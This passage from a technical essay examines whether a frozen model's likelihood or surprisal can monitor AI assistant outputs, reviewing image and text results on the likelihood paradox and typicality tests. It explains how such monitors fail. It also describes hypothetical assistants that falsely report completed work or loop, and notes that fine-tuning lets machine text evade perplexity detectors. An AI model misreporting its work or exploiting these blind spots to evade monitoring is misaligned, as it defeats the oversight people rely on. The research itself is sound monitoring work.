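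Nalisnick and colleagues' figures allow a rough split of the CIFAR-10 model's score on house numbers into entropy and KL divergence. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigns new house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy can't be higher than that. The CIFAR-10 model assigns them 2.389, of which at least 0.332 must therefore be KL divergence, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model is thus a much worse model of house numbers than one trained on them, but the penalty this adds to its score is too small to offset how much less varied house numbers are than CIFAR-10 images.

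Even if unfamiliar images score higher on average, training images could still score higher in many individual pairs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to limit how often this can happen. If a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random training image by μ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of σ, then the unfamiliar image scores higher in at least 1 − σ²/μ² of all pairs. With μ at 3,300 bits and σ at 1,000 bits (an invented figure), that is at least 90.8% of pairs.

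Researchers disagree about how much of the failure entropy explains. If house numbers never occur in the source of CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density, KL(q ‖ p) would be infinite, and the detector would catch every one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that real models don't behave like this, so poor fit may be part of the cause. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, are sceptical of the zero-density premise, because even the slightest Gaussian noise on either collection makes its density non-zero everywhere. But a perfect model of slightly noisy CIFAR-10 photographs would still give house numbers very little density, and the KL term would probably outweigh any difference in entropy. Low entropy therefore makes the failure possible, but the model must also give house numbers too much density.

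The identity also holds for discrete data such as tokens. Suppose a support assistant's normal replies average 1.75 bits of surprise per token under the frozen model, and a fault makes it answer every request with the same stock sentence, which averages 1 bit per token. The faulty source has zero entropy and a KL divergence of only 1 bit per token, so its replies look more normal than the working assistant's when judged by average surprise.

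### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Many different densities fit the same training images equally well. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proves that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with the same values on the training images and values as high as you like on any finite set of other images. The construction moves probability from regions without training images to regions around the chosen images. Both densities get the same training score, so training can't favour either. The likelihood a model assigns to unfamiliar images therefore depends mainly on how it was designed.

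They studied how a flow called RealNVP, an older relative of Glow, computes likelihood. Each layer hides part of the image and transforms it using predictions from the rest, and the likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. The hidden pixels usually form a checkerboard, so each one has visible neighbours, which mostly have similar colours. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore easily predict the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict, so pictures of house numbers and pictures with plain backgrounds tend to get high likelihoods.

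Hiding the whole top or bottom half of the image did not prevent this. The first layer predicted its half badly, as expected, because training on images of clothing doesn't teach a model how to complete half a digit. But the second and third layers reconstructed theirs almost perfectly. The flow had learned to use the first layer to encode information about the top half in the values of the bottom half, which the next layer then decoded.

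Kirichenko and colleagues then narrowed the networks inside the layers so that they couldn't simply copy their input. With clothing and digits, the training images now scored higher than the unfamiliar ones. With faces and house numbers, the gap shrank, but house numbers still scored slightly higher. They also trained flows to raise the likelihood of one collection while lowering that of another. These flows told the two apart, so flows have the capacity to make the distinction. But this training requires examples of the unfamiliar data, and developers don't have examples of failures they haven't foreseen.

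Detection improved more when the flow was trained on image embeddings instead of pixels. Each embedding was a set of 1,792 numbers computed from the image by EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. On raw pixels, SVHN's images of house numbers had the highest likelihood whether the flow had been trained on CIFAR-10, CelebA or SVHN. On embeddings, each flow gave the highest average likelihood to the dataset it was trained on. AUROC was close to 1 for the flows trained on CelebA and SVHN, and 0.73 for the CIFAR-10 flow tested against SVHN. The smaller number of values can't be the main reason for the improvement, because 1,792 is still more than half of the 3,072 pixel values in each image.

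This is encouraging for using surprise as a detector, but the classifier had already learned which differences between pictures people care about, so the flow no longer had to learn them.

### High density and almost no probability

A model that assigns such high likelihood to house numbers still never produces them when it generates pictures. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show how both facts can be true. A region's probability is roughly its density multiplied by its volume, so a region with very high density can have almost no probability if it is thin enough.

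Their example is a model in three dimensions with two parts. The main part is a flat sheet, wide in two directions and very thin in the third. The other is a thread, wide in one direction and very thin in two. If the wide directions have a standard deviation of 1, the thin ones have 10⁻⁷, and the thread has a millionth of the total probability, then the thread's density at its centre is still ten times as high as the sheet's. A likelihood detector would rate a point there as highly normal, even though only one in a million of the model's samples would come from the thread.

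Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data can vary around a point. It is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread, and it is low for simple images. This gives another reason why the effect occurs with data simpler than the training data. If a model gave high density to more complicated data, that data would fill a thick region with large total probability, so the model would generate such images.

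Kamkari and colleagues also found the effect in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and are behind many current image generators. A diffusion model trained on images of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. A flow trained on clothing gave its own generated images notably lower likelihoods than it gave the digits, which it had never seen.

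Their remedy is to accept an image as familiar only if its likelihood *and* its local dimension are both high. They estimate the dimension from the model that computes the likelihood, so the method needs no second model and no examples of unfamiliar data. With the same underlying models, they report results that match or beat the best earlier methods. Of the proposed repairs, this is the closest in spirit to using a single frozen model. It has no obvious equivalent for text, though, because tokens are discrete and a sentence has no continuous directions in which to vary. (The difference between density and probability is also the starting point for typicality tests, which flag surprisal that is unusually low as well as unusually high.)

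### Densities depend on the units

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more radical objection that would apply even if the model had learned the true density perfectly. A density is probability per unit, so the choice of unit can change which items look unusual.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and larger cubes are more common, with density s/2 for edge length s. We could equally well describe each cube by the area of one face, s², or by its volume, s³. The rule for converting a density to new coordinates f(x) is

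density of f(x) = density of x ÷ |det ∂f/∂x|

where the divisor is the factor by which f stretches space around x. The table compares a small cube with a large one.

| Description of the cube | Density at an edge of 0.5 cm | Density at an edge of 1.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| edge length | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| face area | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| volume | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The small cube looks like the anomaly if we measure edges, the large one does if we measure volumes, and neither does if we measure face areas. The factory and the cubes are the same in all three cases, and all three densities are correct.

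Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any continuous scoring of the data, some reversible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score, so it can produce any ranking of normal and abnormal points. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the data follow a standard bell curve, for example, doesn't protect a detector from such a swap.

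Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector, but point out that ordinary pixel values also depend on somebody's choices about cameras, sensors and image processing. They illustrate the problem with an artificial picture made mostly of near-black pixels, with a few white ones that anyone would pick out as odd. The near-black pixels are about a thousand times as common, but they are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times as large, so the true density is the same for both. A density threshold singles out one particular shade of dark grey instead of the white pixels.

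This argument is about continuous data and, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, doesn't apply directly to discrete inputs such as tokens. A token has a probability rather than a probability density, and relabelling the tokens doesn't change it. They add that discrete inputs still involve arbitrary choices about how to split text into tokens and which variants to treat as different.

Li and colleagues give an example of how much that can matter. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will typically give any particular dog a hundredth of the probability of any particular cat. If the aim is to detect other animals, this difference is useless and may be harmful. Modeling only "dog" and "cat" would solve the problem, but somebody would have to know in advance which differences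 don't matter. The example applies to text as well, because if a message can be worded in a thousand ways, its probability is split among all of them.

### Newer and better models

The problem also occurs in a newer model than those in the 2018 experiments. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, a far stronger image generator than Glow. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which approximates surprisal. This score detected unfamiliar pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well, but it failed badly on close-up photographs of textures, such as stripes. When they added noise to texture photographs and had the model remove it, the model often restored them accurately, although textures were not part of its training data. It had learned to handle image detail in general, much as Kirichenko and colleagues' flow had learned to copy neighbouring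 pixels.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a better density model makes a better detector. They trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted faces worst were poor detectors. Detection improved with better fit up to a point, then got worse as the fit kept improving.

In another experiment, they fitted a bell curve to each ImageNet class, using an image classifier's internal features instead of pixels. They then deliberately worsened the fit by gradually replacing the curves' measured shape with a sphere. The likelihood of familiar images fell, but detection of unfamiliar ones improved at every step. As in the mixture argument, the reason is that a detector needs the ratio of two probabilities, and an accurate model of normal data supplies only one of them.

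A larger or newer frozen model may be a better monitor, but a developer can't tell that from its likelihood on ordinary data alone.

### A repair from 2026

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, target the entropy term directly. If house numbers get too high a likelihood because they are too simple, adding noise to them should correct the ranking. Kim and Yoon first tested this by adding noise only to the images they already knew were house numbers. AUROC rose from near zero to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about a hundredth of the brightness range. Noise that faint hardly alters what a picture shows, so this is good evidence that the likelihood depends heavily on fine detail.

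In real monitoring, the images that need noise aren't marked, so Kim and Yoon's method uses a second network, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to measure how similar each test image is to its closest training image. The less similar it is, the more noise they add before the flow scores it. As a control, they also removed the picture and had the flow score only the noise. The table gives AUROC for some of their ten pairs, using a more recent flow than Glow.

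| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Picture plus noise | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.026 means that the flow gave the house number the higher likelihood in about 97% of image pairs. A detector that flagged high-likelihood images instead of low-likelihood ones would have been excellent here, but useless with the two datasets swapped, where flagging low likelihood scored 0.997. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar data to expect can't tell which detector to use.

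The last two columns suggest that the flow contributes very little to the method's apparent success. Scoring pure noise works as well as scoring the picture, because the amount of noise already encodes the similarity. The similarity alone does as well as or slightly better than everything else in the table. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and don't claim that their method beats it.

In one of their experiments, the flow does contribute to detection. They replaced the real similarity with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.76, and the full method reached between 0.78 and 0.82. But they used flows trained on house numbers, where plain likelihood had scored at least 0.995 without any noise, so the repair made the likelihood a much worse detector.

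One result in the table also helps the defence. On clothing and digits, the pair with which Nalisnick and colleagues demonstrated the problem, plain likelihood now gets 0.88. Both the flow and the image preparation have changed, so it's hard to say which change is responsible, but the effect clearly isn't a fixed property of a pair of datasets.

### Where the effect is absent

Likelihood works much better on tables, which hold much of the world's monitoring data, such as sensor readings and medical measurements. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained simple flows on the normal rows of 47 tables and used likelihood to pick out the anomalies. They used every table in a standard benchmark, so they could not have selected favourable ones. The average AUROC was 0.86, higher than for any of the 13 other methods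 they tried. It fell below 0.5 on only one table, a yeast dataset, where it was 0.47 and most of the other methods were also below 0.5. In a much smaller earlier test, Kirichenko and colleagues also found that flows trained on tables gave familiar data higher likelihoods than unfamiliar data.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that tables have fewer values per item, usually under 100, so the small advantages for simple data add up to less. In the bell-curve example above, where the unfamiliar data were half as spread out as the training data, the AUROC would be about 0.30 with one value per item and 0.02 with ten. The second is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions in which the data vary, as a share of the number of values per item. This share was at most 2% for four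 image collections and between 39% and 81% for four of the tables.

They tested the first reason by reducing images to a smaller number of independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with more classes) and tested on house numbers, AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. For a flow trained on faces, it rose from 0.12 to 0.47. The detector was still worse than guessing in both cases, so the number of values can't be the whole explanation. It probably also matters that an anomaly in a table is often an extreme value, which lies outside the normal data rather than inside them.

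The effect was also rare on embeddings of images and text, where the flow beat the other neural methods on nine of ten collections. However, its AUROC on the text collections, which consist of news and reviews, ranged from only 0.50 to 0.76. On IMDb film reviews, the flow's likelihood did no better than guessing, and the best of the other neural methods reached only 0.54.

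## What surprise tracks in text

The objection about units of measurement doesn't apply to language models, but the entropy argument does, so a model can assign a higher likelihood to very predictable text than to the text it was trained on. In experiments, this happens with some kinds of text but not most.

### Reviews, news and repeated phrases

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on one dataset at a time and treated high perplexity as a sign that text came from a different dataset. On twelve pairs of datasets that differed mainly in style or subject area, such as film reviews and local business reviews, AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. It stayed above 0.5 when they swapped the two datasets in a pair, whereas the image models in the previous section failed in one direction.

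Changes of topic were harder to detect. With GPT-2 fine-tuned on the five most common categories of a news site, AUROC was only 0.60 for articles from the other 36. The categories probably overlap, since even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups reached only 0.72. The hardest ordinary case, with an AUROC of 0.535, was a set of film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. Turning a favourable review into a hostile one therefore hardly changed its surprise. This is discouraging for a safety check, because a false report can differ from a true one by as few words.

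The likelihood paradox did appear when text was repetitive. For these tests, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of sentences from a reasoning dataset, then scored altered pairs. Adding "and true is true" once to the second sentence gave an AUROC of 0.42. Adding it five times to the first sentence gave 0.20, so the padded pairs usually had lower surprise scores than ordinary ones. Yet a simple word-counting classifier trained on labelled examples detected the padding perfectly. The lowest AUROC, 0.045, was for pairs whose second sentence copied most of the first but replaced a word with its opposite. This made the sentences contradict each other, but GPT-2 could predict nearly all of the second by copying the first.

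AI agents sometimes get stuck in loops, which a surprise score is badly suited to detect. Suppose an agent writes the same error message 50 times, and the first copy averages 2 bits per token and the rest 0.1 (invented figures). The whole output then averages about 0.14 bits per token, far below any normal reply.

GPT-2 in these tests was fitted to narrow datasets, so it was clear what counted as unfamiliar. There is some evidence that surprise tracks familiarity for a model pretrained on much of the web. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a statement's perplexity to measure how unfamiliar it is to a language model. The researchers checked this measure on OLMo, a family of models with public pretraining data. They also repeated their main analysis with counts of how often short word sequences occur, and reached the same conclusions. This supports assumption 2 for short factual statements,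 although these counts also measure wording rather than meaning.

### A model's surprise at its own summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to monitoring. They gave a model an unfamiliar document, had it write a summary or translation, and measured the model's surprise at its own output. The summariser was trained on BBC news articles and the translator on a standard English-French collection. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this with their own models. The table gives AUROC from both papers, treating high surprise as a sign of an unfamiliar source.

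| Task | Unfamiliar source | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Summarising | articles from 38 publishers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Summarising | Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Summarising | casual dialogues | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Translating | legal texts | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Translating | medical texts | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Translating | IT texts | 0.34 | 0.91 |
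| Translating | film subtitles | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Both summarisers assigned lower average surprise to their output on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC articles they had been trained to summarise. Ren and colleagues describe a common failure that may help explain this. Given a CNN article, their model often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. This is a real example of the failure imagined in the previous section, where a faulty assistant's stock sentence looked more normal than proper replies.

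The translation results are harder to interpret because the two papers report opposite results for IT texts and subtitles. A monitor that flagged high surprise would have done much worse than guessing in the earlier experiment and very well in the later one. Ren and colleagues trained their translator for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000, which may partly explain the difference. A developer could not have relied on either result for a new model without testing the monitor on that model.

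Hofmann and colleagues found that perplexity was competitive with other detectors in translation but not in summarisation. They attribute the difference to the number of acceptable answers. A source sentence leaves a translator few options, so a surprising translation may well indicate a problem. An article has many good summaries, so each is somewhat surprising. By this account, surprise should work better for narrow tasks, such as filling in a form, than for open conversation. However, this account doesn't explain the poor translation results of 2022.

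### Wording, names and format

Open-ended replies have the same difficulty as summaries, because a message's probability is divided among all its possible wordings. Suppose an assistant reports success with probability 1/2 and has 1,024 equally likely ways to word the report. Each wording then has a surprisal of 11 bits, of which 1 bit comes from the message and 10 from the choice of words. If the assistant reports an error with probability 1/8 and has only 16 equally likely wordings for it, each error report has a surprisal of 7 bits, so it scores as more normal than a success report even though the assistant is less likely to report an error.

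Researchers call this surface form competition. It affects even one-word answers, because "Paris" and "PARIS" compete for the same probability. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* limits the problem by scoring only fixed answers, such as the numbers on a rating scale, in a consistent format. A monitor can't do this, because it has to score whatever the assistant writes. (A score called oddballness discounts tokens that are improbable only because there were many equally good alternatives, but it works on one token at a time and not on whole messages.)

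Rare names have a similar effect. A surname that the tokenizer breaks into four or five pieces can add dozens of bits the first time it appears, but very few when the reply repeats it. A list of customers' surnames therefore often has a higher average surprise than an insult in plain English. A less common language raises the score of every sentence, as in the earlier Faroese example.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) shows how much form alone can affect surprise. The researchers used base models to score ordinary answers and equally full answers written under restrictions, such as using no commas or avoiding the word "the". The restricted answers had 1.15 times the perplexity of the ordinary ones for a Llama model and 1.51 times for a Mistral model. These differences are small for the researchers' purpose, as they say, but they amount to 0.20 and 0.59 bits per token, or about 100 and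 300 bits over a 500-token reply.

A text's length also affects its surprisal. Using GPT-2 fine-tuned on paragraph-long film reviews, Arora and colleagues tried to detect reviews of one or two sentences by their total surprisal. Nearly all the short reviews had lower totals than the long ones, so the AUROC was close to 0. Average surprisal per token gave 0.97 on the same data. Averaging doesn't entirely remove the effect of length, because the first few tokens of a text have little context to make them predictable, and they make up a larger share of a short text.

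### One odd token in a long reply

Averaging also dilutes any signal confined to a small part of the reply. If one token adds 15 bits to a 500-token reply, the average rises by 0.03 bits per token. In the to-do list example, the false claim may depend on a single word, such as "added", in a long and otherwise accurate message.

Suppose that the surprisal of individual tokens in good replies has a standard deviation of 3 bits and that tokens vary independently. The average over 500 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.13 bits, which is much larger than 0.03 bits. A threshold that flags 1% of good replies would flag about 1.8% of replies containing the odd token. The true figure would probably be lower, because real replies also differ in topic, format and language.

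A developer could combine the token scores in other ways. The table shows how much the score rises under five methods when a 500-token reply contains one token with 15 extra bits, and when it contains a 20-token passage with 3 extra bits per token. The figures are exact for the average and the total, and upper limits for the other three methods.

| Score | One token, 15 extra bits | 20 tokens, 3 extra bits each |
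|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Total | 15 | 60 |
| Most surprising token | 15 | 3 |
| Highest average in any 20-token window | 0.75 | 3 |
| Average of the least likely 5% of tokens | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Total surprise is useful only for comparing replies of nearly the same length, since nine additional ordinary tokens at 1.75 bits each would add as much as the odd token does.

Scoring only the most surprising token avoids dilution, but long, harmless replies also contain very surprising tokens. If one ordinary token in 1,000 exceeds the limit, a good 500-token reply has a 39% chance of containing at least one such token, and a good 5,000-token reply has a 99% chance. To flag only 1% of good 500-token replies, the developer would have to raise the limit until about one ordinary token in 50,000 exceeded it. Most tokens above that limit would probably be rare names, random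 identifiers and typing errors.

A window is better suited to a passage that is odd throughout. Under the same assumptions, the average of 20 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.67 bits, so a passage that raises it by 3 bits stands out by about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with only 0.9 in the average of the whole reply. But a 500-token reply contains 481 overlapping windows, and the monitor uses the highest average among them, so the limit must be high enough to allow for the occasional postal address or line of code. The developer also has to choose the window's length without knowing how long the bad passages will be, and by the mixture argument, a misbehaving passage may not stay surprising for 20 tokens.

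Scoring a reply by its least likely 5% of tokens can detect several odd words that are far apart, because those tokens can come from anywhere in the reply. In a 500-token reply, the score uses 25 tokens. It discards the evidence that most of the reply is normal, so it largely measures how many names and numbers the reply contains.

Hofmann and colleagues found that averaging also hurts a different kind of detector, which uses a model's internal representation of each token instead of its probability. Earlier methods averaged these representations over the text. Training the detector to give some tokens more weight than others raised AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.69 to 0.97, and this training required only familiar text. Learned weights would probably help with surprise scores too, but this experiment didn't test that.

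An odd word is also easier to detect if it makes the following tokens surprising too. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, measured this effect in 19 open-weight models. While a model was answering a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. In every model, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (0.09 to 0.78 bits) per token, or 0.7 to 6.2 bits in total.

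These numbers are small for such crude tampering. Three judge models, all among the 19 tested, rated between 62% and 97% of each model's altered replies as incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The model with the smallest rise in surprisal, a version of Gemma 4 that was also one of the judges, had 79% of its altered replies rated this way.

Cetoli excluded the replacement word itself, which a monitor would include. "Scarf" in place of "the" would usually have a very high surprisal, so a monitor that looked at individual tokens should detect it easily. Each model was also scored on its own most probable continuation, which makes the surprisal of the following tokens lower than it might otherwise be. A frozen model scoring another system's text might show a larger rise. The experiment also used words that make no sense in context, whereas a misbehaving assistant's "added" fits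 the sentence.

### People are more surprising than machines

The most direct evidence about how surprising AI outputs are comes from research on detecting machine-written text, which finds that they are less surprising than human writing. A monitor that flags high surprise would need the opposite. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared human answers to questions with answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, matched in length to within 20%, and scored them with five older language models. The median perplexity of the AI answers was 24% to 45% of that of the human answers. Under GPT-2 XL, for example, it was 6.4 for ChatGPT and 26.4 for people, a difference of about 2 bits per token.

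AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.93 when low surprise counted as a sign of machine text, but the same scores give between 0.07 and 0.11 when high surprise counts as the sign. A threshold that flags only high surprise would therefore flag human text at a much higher rate than machine text.

There are several likely reasons for this. People choose words partly because of memories and intentions that aren't in the text, so a model can't predict those words well. AI systems often generate text with settings that favour probable tokens. Baidya and colleagues, for example, restricted Mistral-7B to the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, and tilted the odds further towards the likeliest. Giordani's entropy measurements suggest that assistant training also narrows a model's phrasing. Commercial detectors seem to respond to traces of this training, since *Base Models Look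 Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that they often classify text from base models as human.

A developer must therefore base the monitor's limit on the assistant's own good replies. If the limit were set so that 1% of human-written answers exceeded it, almost no assistant reply would, good or bad. Feng and colleagues score the whole conversation, including the human text, so unusual writing by the user could affect the result more than an unusual reply. Even with a limit based on assistant replies, the monitor would tend to flag a reply that quotes a customer's email at length.

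The gap in surprise between human and machine text is smaller for some models than for others. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports AUROC for likelihood scores on a news dataset and a creative writing dataset, again with low surprise as the sign of a machine. AUROC was 0.70 and 0.85 for GPT-4o, 0.89 and 0.92 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.97 and 0.99 for Llama 3. These models are far behind current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how today's assistants would score.

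Even so, low surprise doesn't reliably identify machines either. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that detectors based on raw perplexity wrongly flag some informal human writing. A small amount of further training can also make a model's text about as surprising as a person's. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had four models write tweets on controversial topics, then fine-tuned each on 800 or 2,000 human tweets and had it write more. The table gives AUROC for telling the models' tweets from human ones, with low surprise as the sign of a machine. The same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored every tweet.

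| Model that wrote the tweets | Before fine-tuning | After 800 tweets | After 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

These fine-tuning runs, the most expensive of which cost about $26, used tweets on random topics, so they taught the models how people write on social media rather than what to say about the test topics. This is strong evidence that the score mostly measured style.

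Dawkins and colleagues also tested the most favourable case, in which the same model writes and scores the text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human tweets, likelihood detected 52% of tweets from the original Llama-3-8B, 15% after fine-tuning on 800 tweets, and 9% after fine-tuning on 2,000. Detection might be better on longer text, since tweets are very short. But developers routinely fine-tune assistants to change their tone, and each such change could shift the scores of good replies more than a single false sentence would.

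## Typicality tests

An obvious fix for the likelihood paradox is to flag outputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. An agent stuck in a loop, whose text averages 0.14 bits per token, would then stand out as much as one that writes gibberish. Researchers usually justify this by noting that the single most probable outcome of a random process may almost never occur.

If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which has a surprisal of 41.5 bits. A particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails has a surprisal of 81.1 bits, so 100 heads is about 850 billion times as likely. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads, so the probability of getting 75 heads is 9%, while the probability of getting 100 is about 1 in 3 trillion. Anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin, but a detector that flags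 only high surprisal would rank that sequence as the least suspicious.

The typical set contains the outcomes whose surprisal is close to the average. Formally, a sequence of N independent draws from a distribution p is typical, for a small tolerance ε, if

H(p) − ε ≤ −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H(p) + ε

where H(p) is the entropy of a single draw. As N grows, the probability that a sequence is typical approaches 1, however small ε is. The coin's entropy is 0.81 bits per toss, and 100 heads averages only 0.42, so it is far outside the set. An image is one item rather than a sequence of draws, but it contains many values. Researchers therefore often apply the definition to single items with N = 1, as *SCOPED* (2025) does. An image is then typical if its own surprisal is within ε of the entropy.

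### A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surprisal of a point then depends only on its distance r from the centre:

−log p(x) = 1536 log 2π + r²/2

Under a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a sample's surprise is r²/2 plus a constant, where r is its distance from the centre in standard deviations. Surprise is therefore lowest at the centre. But r² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so r is usually close to √3072, or about 55.4, and nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between 53 and 58 standard deviations from the centre. The log density is about 1,536 nats (2,216 bits) higher at the centre than at a typical sample, but the chance that a sample falls within 40 standard deviations of the centre is below 1 in 10¹¹⁵.

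This is because there is much more space farther out. From half the typical distance to the typical distance, the density falls by a factor of 2¹⁶⁶², but the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that something similar explains their 2018 results. Glow assigns high likelihoods to images of house numbers but never generates them, much as a high-dimensional bell curve almost never generates points near its centre.

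### The test

Their test compares the average surprisal of a batch of M images with the average for familiar data:

1. Average the surprisal of all the training images, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many random batches of M images, with replacement, from familiar images that the model was not trained on. Record how far each batch's average is from the training average, in either direction. Statisticians call this repeated drawing a bootstrap.
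3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch if its average is farther from the training average than the threshold.

The test needs no examples of unfamiliar data, and most of the computation happens before any new image arrives. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in various typefaces.

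| Model and its training images | Images in the batch | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
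| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 model wrongly flagged about 1% of familiar batches, and none of the other models flagged more than 5%. With batches of ten, the test therefore solves the best-known cases of the likelihood paradox, and it works in both directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN without anyone specifying the direction in advance.

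Estimating the entropy from the training images worked better than estimating it from images the model generates, although theory calls for generated images because the model's own distribution defines the typical set. With Glow trained on images of clothing, the test detected all of the NotMNIST batches of 25 when the estimate came from training images, and none when it came from generated images. In practice, the test therefore measures whether scores resemble those of the training data.

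### Unfamiliar data with ordinary scores

The test fails when unfamiliar data have about the same average surprisal as familiar data. PixelCNN, for example, gave letters and clothing almost the same range of likelihoods, so larger batches didn't help. The test easily detected the same letters when it used the variational autoencoder, so success depends on both the model and the data.

The test also did poorly on CIFAR-100 when Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, flagging only about 20% of batches even when each contained 150 images. Nalisnick and colleagues weren't surprised, because they consider the two datasets overlapping. They were more puzzled by a Glow trained on celebrity faces, which gave faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 nearly the same likelihoods. The average likelihood of the CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new faces was, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR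 images would also have flagged the new faces.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain how such coincidences can arise. A typicality test checks only the sum of the incoming data's entropy and its KL divergence from the model. Suppose that an assistant's good replies average 1.75 bits per token, of which 1.5 is entropy and 0.25 is divergence. A faulty assistant whose replies were much more repetitive (0.5 bits of entropy) and much less like what the model predicts (1.25 bits of divergence) would also average 1.75.

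Li and colleagues argue that typicality has much the same faults as density. Their earlier example of 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds can illustrate this. Each dog breed has a surprisal of 11.0 bits and each cat breed 4.3, so the average is 7.6 bits and no familiar animal is close to it. If the model mistakenly gave an unfamiliar animal a probability of 1 in 200, which is 7.6 bits, that animal would look perfectly typical. The guarantee that nearly everything familiar is typical holds for long sequences of similar, independent parts. But an assistant's replies include one-word confirmations, poems and computer code, so the range of normal scores has to be wide, and a bad reply can easily fall inside it.

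A model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, so unfamiliar data are more likely to fall within it. This is a problem for typicality tests that use a frozen model trained on much of the web, because the model's typical set includes a great variety of text.

### Single outputs and pooled outputs

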